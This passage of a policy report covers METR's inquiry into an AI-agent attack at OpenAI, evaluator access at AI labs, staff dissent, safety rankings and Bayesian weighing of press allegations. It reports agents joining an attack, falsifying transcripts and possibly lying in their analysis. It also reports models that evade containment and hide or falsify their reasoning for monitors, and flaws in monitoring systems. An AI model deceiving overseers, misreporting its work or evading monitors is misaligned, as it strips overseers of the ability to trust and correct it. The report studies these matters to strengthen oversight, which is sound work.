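The public account of how OpenAI handled the incident is its own. In July, OpenAI (2026) said that its board's Safety and Security Committee was overseeing the review. The *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* added that outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, had helped validate key findings. METR did not see this report before publication and did not check it. OpenAI's and METR's documents came out on the same day, so a reader could easily assume that METR had confirmed OpenAI's timeline of missed alerts.

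### What OpenAI removed, and what METR doubted

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report except a general description of the inquiry's scope and terms. The private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30, so METR paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed some context about how the main model was trained and used.

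METR dealt with this by stating on the first page that OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where the text said so. Readers can at least learn from this whether the people who saw the missing material think it matters.

METR acknowledged other weaknesses. Many transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so AI agents did most of the reading. One agent missed a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that the model had lied in its analysis. The transcripts were also flawed, since agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of them.

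The investigators also could not run the research model responsible for most of the attack. OpenAI said it had cut off all access to the model, even for its own researchers. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR had said a month earlier that investigators should be able to run every model involved, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. At OpenAI, they could interview staff but could not run every model or search the training data.

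### Evaluators with a desk

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a company with nearly the same access as an employee. They could notice a problem before it becomes an incident and compare what staff say at different times.

OpenAI tried a small external review of its monitoring system from 21 July to 11 August, separately from the Hugging Face inquiry. METR and Redwood each sent one researcher, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The researchers could read internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, but only with an escort and on OpenAI's devices, which never left the building. They found flaws in the system. OpenAI said it had patched those that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the patches.

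Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun acting on its September pledge to bring in outside evaluators. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reported that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams.

Independent reviewers may not see customer data, legally privileged information or model architectures. The lack of access to architectures also affects safety work on monitorability. METR could measure how much reasoning one of Anthropic's models writes down, but it would have trouble judging whether the next design would write down less for humans to read.

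METR is the only evaluator with this much access. Anthropic is setting up two lower tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is in that tier.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should be independent and hold no equity in the company they assess. The consulting firm Accenture, Anthropic's first named embedded evaluator, does not clearly meet the first condition. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the work, and the two already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

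OpenAI's contracts of 16 November are narrower. Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months to examine whether models could secretly work against their developers. METR can set its own priorities, but only within the one training run it examines. Transluce has six weeks to assess OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

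These projects are sensible, but Zvi points out that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which he considers an evaluator's main job. Korbak, METR's former contact at OpenAI, called Altman's September promise of "employee-like access" an "awkward overpromise". OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

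### Can staff speak freely to an evaluator?

Anthropic encourages employees to share information with METR's team as they would with colleagues who work on the same risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The day before the access agreement became public, METR had proposed that developers allow private staff interviews. Employees will say more about their managers if nobody from the company is listening or can look up whom they met. It is not clear whether Anthropic has guaranteed such interviews.

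OpenAI's rules are tighter. Apollo may talk only to staff whom OpenAI has authorised, though it can suggest names, as UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reported. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team must bring in OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). In the same report, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's Slack messages.

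This would defeat much of the purpose for the engineer with the unread logs. If she were not on the approved list, she could not tell Apollo about the gap without her employer learning that she had tried. California's SB 53 would not protect the conversation either.

An approved list can distort what evaluators hear even if the people on it are honest. Suppose 60 people worked on a test and six of them think managers ignored a warning. An evaluator who interviewed nine of the 60 at random would meet at least one of the six with probability

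1 − (54/60 × 53/59 × … × 46/52) ≈ 0.64.

If the company's list left out those six, the probability would be zero. A manager could leave them out without meaning to hide anything, by approving the people who know the system best and have time to talk.

OpenAI's caution is partly reasonable, because an engineer chatting over lunch may reveal a secret unrelated to the assessment or repeat a rumour as fact. The company could reduce both risks by training staff on what to leave out and letting evaluators choose whom they meet.

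### Can the evaluator publish without consent?

Anthropic has given up any veto over METR's findings on the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions, but only in narrowly defined categories, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material.

OpenAI's terms for outside evaluators have improved since the summer. In the pilot, OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public got a broad summary. The evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed. Under the November terms, Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may remove confidential evidence, but it can't remove a finding merely because the finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Transluce has less freedom because it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

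Apollo's contract also bars it from publishing information from its conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. This keeps one person's mistake out of a public report. But if a warning was dismissed, the only record may be the memory of the person who gave it, and OpenAI would then have to confirm a complaint against itself before Apollo could publish it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions, which tells readers that something is in dispute.

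Even when reviewers have the right to publish, others may not be able to check their report. In November, METR reported that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* says METR spent about 11 weeks studying internal data and also interviewed employees, but Anthropic's redactions kept it from giving more detailed estimates.

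In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish conceded that the company had "redacted a lot" and that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show rivals how to go faster. This review was separate from the embedded arrangement, but the same conflict between confidentiality and outside checking will arise there. METR's independence matters more when readers can't see the evidence, because they have to rely on its judgement.

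### Dependence, leaks and too few people

METR takes no fees, but it needs companies to keep inviting it. It admitted that it worried, while drafting the Hugging Face report, about discouraging other developers from bringing in outside reviewers, and that this worry affected some of its judgement calls. In an earlier review of four companies, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), it tried not to invite comparisons between them. METR stood by the conclusions of both reports.

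Some evidence suggests that this dependence has limits. METR's report on Anthropic's accelerating research appeared shortly before the company's share sale and soon after its chief executive had called for a slower pace. A reviewer anxious to please the company would have published at another time. Reviewers can also lean against a company. Greenblatt had argued against the kind of model designs OpenAI was pursuing, so OpenAI could reasonably want a second investigator with different views.

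A more lasting answer is to have someone other than the company choose the reviewers. Anthropic has compared its arrangement to bank supervision, in which examiners work permanently inside the largest banks. But a regulator sends those examiners, and a bank can't end the arrangement because it dislikes their questions. A commenter on the forum copy of METR's report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, wanted reviewers to have the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash, required by law if companies refuse.

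Companies also fear that evaluators will carry secrets to rivals or the press, which seems to have shaped OpenAI's leak inquiry. The pilot's escorts and locked-down devices show that a company can guard against theft while letting outsiders read its code. The risk of theft therefore doesn't explain why evaluators should be barred from reading internal messages. A company could let them search its messages for a named test over a few weeks, on its own machines, and remove any secrets before publication.

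A shortage of reviewers may be harder to fix. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expected METR's team to spend most of its time keeping up with the documents. His own industry would benefit from bigger audits, but METR's experience with the Hugging Face transcripts supports his view, since three people needed unreliable AI agents to get through one week of records. A large firm such as Accenture can supply more staff, but it has the business ties that evaluators objected to.

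The shortage is mainly of people who understand frontier models. Finding out what happened to a warning takes different skills, such as interviewing witnesses and putting emails in chronological order, which many employment lawyers and former investigators have. A company could therefore start an outside inquiry into a disputed dismissal this month.

### Would an auditor have to look at dissent?

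The White House accord of September 2026 does not appear to require it. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the accord, which is voluntary. Anthropic describes the relevant pledge as a commitment to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators, and the Associated Press reported that the accord also covers internal controls and a board committee. OpenAI, quoted by ITPro, said it had agreed to independent assessments of its "safety controls". A company could keep that promise by having an auditor test its monitors every year, without letting the auditor ask what happened to an employee who said the monitors were off.

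States can make outside checks compulsory, and Illinois's SB 315 and California's legislation on auditors are part of that effort. California's SB 53 already requires large developers to describe in their safety frameworks how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. How much an audit helps an employee with a warning depends a lot on what the law requires the auditor to compare.

An audit limited to models and safeguards doesn't cover how a company handles dissent. An audit of whether a company followed its published safety framework may cover it, depending on what the framework includes. Anthropic's framework includes its rules on reports of noncompliance, so an auditor would have reason to ask whether the company investigated each report and told the board. OpenAI keeps its Raising Concerns Policy separate from its Preparedness Framework, so an audit of the framework could leave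 the policy out.

Lawmakers could close this gap by also requiring auditors to draw a random sample of the reports that directors receive each quarter under SB 53, as METR did with the agents' messages, and to trace each report to the person who decided what to do about it. Auditors could later use the same sample to check for retaliation, at least against employees who had given their names.

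## How should press reports, rankings and other evidence be weighed together?

Independent reviewers have examined only a few of the disputes at AI companies, and courts have examined fewer still. For the rest, outsiders rely on news reports whose sources they can't question, rankings that reduce a lot of evidence to one grade, and whatever documents have become public. All of these are useful, but readers can easily count the same evidence twice or take it to prove more than it does.

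### What two dozen anonymous sources can support

On 24 November 2026, Mills reported in Axios that OpenAI and Anthropic had unreleased models so powerful that "many employees" no longer believed the companies could release them safely. She cited more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. They said the models had become difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Staff were debating whether to keep future models internal, and whether to train new ones at all.

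So many sources are good evidence that the debate is real, since the story could not have come from one disgruntled employee. Anthropic's own publications support part of the story. In August the company described an internal "Model 2" that appeared more powerful than Mythos, then its top model, and said it did not plan to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). It also raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low". Mills's sources may have meant other models, but Anthropic was already holding back a stronger one.

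The number of sources doesn't show how common the fear is. Mills does not say how many of them worked at each company, and some worked at neither. Reporters look for worried people, who are also more willing to talk. Suppose the two companies have 10,000 employees between them. A reporter could find her 25 sources and write the same article whether 5% of those employees (500 people) or 50% (5,000) shared the fear. After the article appeared, Senator Brian Schatz nevertheless described the alarm as nearly universal, according to IBTimes UK.

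The article also doesn't show that executives ignored the problem. Employees told Mills they feared that executives would choose profits over safety and felt that executives had become out of touch. These are a prediction and an impression, not accounts of a particular executive receiving a warning and dismissing it. On that question, the messages about missing monitors that the New York Times saw from two OpenAI employees are better evidence than two dozen people's descriptions of a mood. Representative Greg Casar said the public should hear directly from Mills's sources. If they testified, someone could ask them what they told their managers and when, but they would lose their anonymity.

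Executives had also spoken publicly about the same dangers. In August, Altman said that OpenAI's unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment", according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as writing that racing forward at all costs "seems absurd" once one grasps how serious the stakes are. These statements are a fair answer to the charge that executives don't understand the risk, but a weaker one to the charge about profits, because a chief executive can understand a danger and release the model anyway.

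OpenAI told Mills that its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. It also cited pretraining delays for a recent model, possibly the same delay that Amodei announced six days later. A delay is stronger evidence than a statement of intent because the company loses something by delaying. IBTimes UK noted that the article included no response from executives to the specific charge about profits.

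### One investigation, five articles

Daily Sabah, IBTimes UK, Mint and Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* all retold Mills's story. None cites an employee its own reporters interviewed, so all five articles, including Mills's, are based on one investigation.

The claim also changed as it was reported. Axios' headline called the models "too powerful to ever release", although the article said some insiders thought the problem could be fixed. Mint wrote that researchers and executives were divided, but Mills had described a debate inside the companies without placing executives on one side. Business Today's headline put "Stop training new models" in quotation marks, but the words were Mills's summary of what some insiders thought.

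Separate articles can share a source too. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), published in August, quoted an unnamed person who described "real concern internally" among researchers. That person may also be one of the two dozen sources in the November article, so readers can't treat the August article as independent confirmation, though it does show that someone was describing such concern three months earlier.

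### How the AI Safety Index grades companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. Three of the indicators concern dissent. The first measures how much of its whistleblowing policy a company has published, and the second scores the policy's quality on 29 features, such as whether staff can appeal. The third, reporting culture, covers what has happened in practice, including known cases, the use of non-disparagement clauses, leaks, and what leaders say about internal critics. All three are in the governance and accountability domain, which also includes an indicator on the company's legal structure.

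The Institute collected public documents and news reports up to 3 June 2026 and sent each company a questionnaire. Five of the nine companies answered, though Z.ai, a Chinese developer, skipped the questions on whistleblowing. The Institute says it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume their official reports are truthful.

Seven outside experts on AI and its governance, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, then graded the companies. Each expert gave a company one letter grade in each domain they knew best, and decided how much each indicator should count. The Institute averaged the grades and kept each expert's grades confidential. Because the grades cover whole domains, the Institute publishes no separate grade for reporting culture, and a company could make up for a poor record on dissent with a good legal structure.

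| Company | Governance and accountability | Policy quality, out of 10 | Recent or most notable entry on reporting culture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B | 5.7 | No known incidents since mid-2025 |
| OpenAI | C | 5.4 | Dismissal of the executive Ryan Beiermeister |
| Google DeepMind | C− | 5.6 | An engineer's claim that Google dismissed him for protesting against its military work for Israel, which Google disputes |
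| Meta | D+ | 4.7 | An arbitration order against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director who wrote a critical memoir |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.5 | Dismissal in 2021 of an employee who had accused her manager of sexual assault |
| xAI | F | 1.0 | A leak about staff who were asked to record their faces to train Grok |
| Mistral | F | 0.5 | No public record of incidents |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.0 | No public record of incidents |
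| Z.ai | F | 0.0 | No public record of incidents |

News coverage mostly reported the overall grades. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), for example, reported that Anthropic came first with a C+, ahead of OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each. Those grades average all six domains, so they are weak evidence of whether staff can speak up.

The quality scores also reflect secrecy, because the Institute gives zero for any feature on which it has no information. Mistral says it has a formal whistleblower policy and an anonymous channel, but it has not published the policy or an answer to the questionnaire. It told the news agency AFP that the Index's framework does not suit its approach to developing models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral releases models that anyone can download and modify,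 which may be a reason to judge its safeguards differently, but its staff need a way to report problems as much as other companies' staff do.

Some scores are also debatable. OpenAI got zero for anonymous reporting with two-way communication, although its January policy says investigators can question anonymous reporters without learning who they are. The Institute may have wanted stronger technical guarantees, but it gives no reasons in its table.

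The entries on reporting culture can't settle a disputed dismissal. OpenAI dismissed Beiermeister in January 2026, citing sexual discrimination, after she had opposed a planned erotica feature in ChatGPT. The Index's short entry includes neither her reply nor any evidence of the managers' motive. Another entry concerns a Google sales employee who said the company had retaliated against her for reporting a manager's sexual misconduct. A tribunal dismissed all her claims, and the case did not concern AI safety. Meta's entry is more informative because it describes an order against Wynn-Williams, which exists regardless of anyone's motive. She faces a fine of $50,000 each time she breaks it, and the experts concluded that enforcing her non-disparagement agreement undermined Meta's reasonable written policy.

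OpenAI's grade also predates the Hugging Face breach and the dismissal of the three safety researchers, so it doesn't reflect either event.

### No known cases

A lack of public cases can mean that managers deal with concerns early or that staff are afraid to complain, and it does little to show which. Suppose a company where staff can speak freely has an 80% chance of going two years without a public case, and a company where they are afraid has a 70% chance. If a reader first thought a company was equally likely to be either kind, two years without a case would raise the probability that its staff can speak freely from 50% to only 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.7), or about 53%.

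The Index's experts ran into this problem with DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral. Some found little to evaluate, while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation there. Anthropic also had no known recent incidents but got a B, so its grade must come from other evidence, such as its published policy and its public renunciation of non-disparagement clauses.

When managers resolve a concern, it rarely becomes public. Three-quarters of recipients of whistleblower awards from the US Securities and Exchange Commission had first tried to raise the matter at work, according to *Call on AI Companies: Publish Your Whistleblowing Policies*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. That figure covers only people who went to the regulator, so readers can't use it to estimate how often internal reports succeed.

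Visible criticism is better evidence of openness than silence, but it can also mislead. In September, Tomek Korbak posted about being free to criticise OpenAI, which could reasonably have reassured a reader. Within about three weeks the company had dismissed him, for reasons it says were unrelated.

### What a staff survey could add

Under the Institute's standard for good practice, a company should run at least one anonymous survey in which 70% or more of staff agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear, and it should have had no credible retaliation case in the past two years. The Index's entries on the nine companies cite no such survey. The Institute's questionnaire is not a substitute, because companies answer it on their employees' behalf.

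Readers could interpret a company's published survey only if it included the response rate. If 1,000 employees received the question, 300 answered and 240 of those agreed, the company could announce that 80% of respondents feel safe. But the true share of employees would be 24% if all 700 who didn't answer were afraid, and 94% if none of them were. With 900 answers and the same 80% agreement, the true share would be between 72% and 82%, which would meet the Institute's standard even in the worst case. Employees who fear their employer may also be afraid to answer its surveys, so an outside organisation should collect the answers. It should report safety teams separately if they are large enough to protect individuals, because a company-wide average could hide a team in which half the members were afraid.

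### Checking an allegation step by step

Suppose a newspaper cites three unnamed employees as saying that a frontier developer's leaders "ignored a safety warning". The warning came from the engineer who had found nine days of unread test logs. A careful reader could assess the allegation as follows.

1. **State a claim that someone could check.** "Ignored" might mean that the leaders never read the warning, or that they read it and disagreed. A checkable version is that the chief executive knew about the unread logs before the release meeting and approved the release without having anyone read them.
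2. **Separate the event from the motive.** The chief executive might have wanted to keep the launch date, or might have learned that a second monitor had covered the same machines. The claim should leave this open.
3. **Trace each source to its origin.** If all three employees heard the story from the engineer, the newspaper has one source for what happened, plus two people who found her believable.
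4. **Look for a record made at the time.** The best one here would be the briefing paper for the meeting, with the chief executive's reply.
5. **Get the company's answer.** "We take safety seriously" doesn't address the claim. "The chief executive received the paper after the release" does, and email records could confirm or refute it.
6. **Decide in advance what would change the verdict.** Someone who can't name any such evidence has already made up their mind.

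The reader can also put rough numbers on the evidence. Before seeing the article, she thinks the claim has a 30% chance of being true, which is odds of 30 to 70. She thinks a newspaper would be twice as likely to print this report if the claim were true as if it were false. She multiplies her odds by this ratio, following Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability. The odds become 60 to 70, or a probability of about 46%.

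Then the briefing paper comes out. It lists the unread logs, and the chief executive has written "noted, go ahead" on it. She judges that such a document is eight times as likely to turn up if the claim is true as if it is false. It could still mislead her, for example if someone read the logs between the note and the release. The odds rise to 480 to 70, a probability of 87%.

A second newspaper now publishes the story, citing the same three employees. If she counted it as independent and doubled the odds again, she would reach 960 to 70, or 93%. Her remaining doubt would fall from 13% to 7%, although she had learned nothing new. Each retelling counted this way adds to the error. Someone who doubled the odds for Mills's article and again for each of its four retellings would go from 30% to 93% without seeing any documents.

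The same problem arises if the first newspaper based its report on the briefing paper. The article then adds almost no evidence beyond that paper, so the reader should multiply only by eight, which gives 77%.

The company's answer can lower the estimate. Suppose its email records show that the chief executive opened the paper only after the release and wrote the note then. If the reader thinks such records are 20 times as likely when the claim is false, the odds that it is true fall from 480:70 to 24:70, a probability of about 26%. That is below her starting estimate, so she was right to wait for the company's side.

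Her 87% estimate covers what happened but not why. If she thinks there is an even chance that the launch date was the reason, the probability that the chief executive knew about the logs and put the schedule first is 0.87 × 0.5, or about 44%. She could say that he probably approved the release knowing about the gap, but not that he probably did so to meet a deadline.

### Why the ratios are judgements

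Nobody has counted how often newspapers print such reports about true allegations and about false ones, so the reader has to estimate the ratio. She might give more weight to a reporter who has seen messages than to one who has only heard about them, and less to a newspaper that is suing the company. The ratio should be lower for a leaked document if the leaker could have held back others that supported the opposite conclusion. The same caution applies to documents the company chooses to release.

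Reasonable people will choose different ratios and starting points, and the result depends on both. Starting from 30%, ratios of 1.5 for the article and 4 for the briefing paper give 72%, while ratios of 3 and 15 give 95%. With the original ratios of 2 and 8, someone who trusts the company and starts at 10% ends at 64%, while someone who distrusts it and starts at 50% ends at 94%. The result of 87% is therefore far less precise than it looks, and "probably true" would be a better description.

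Writing the numbers down is still useful because it shows where two people disagree. If one trusts the company more than the other does, they can check whether its earlier denials were true. If they disagree about the briefing paper, they can ask for the email it came with.
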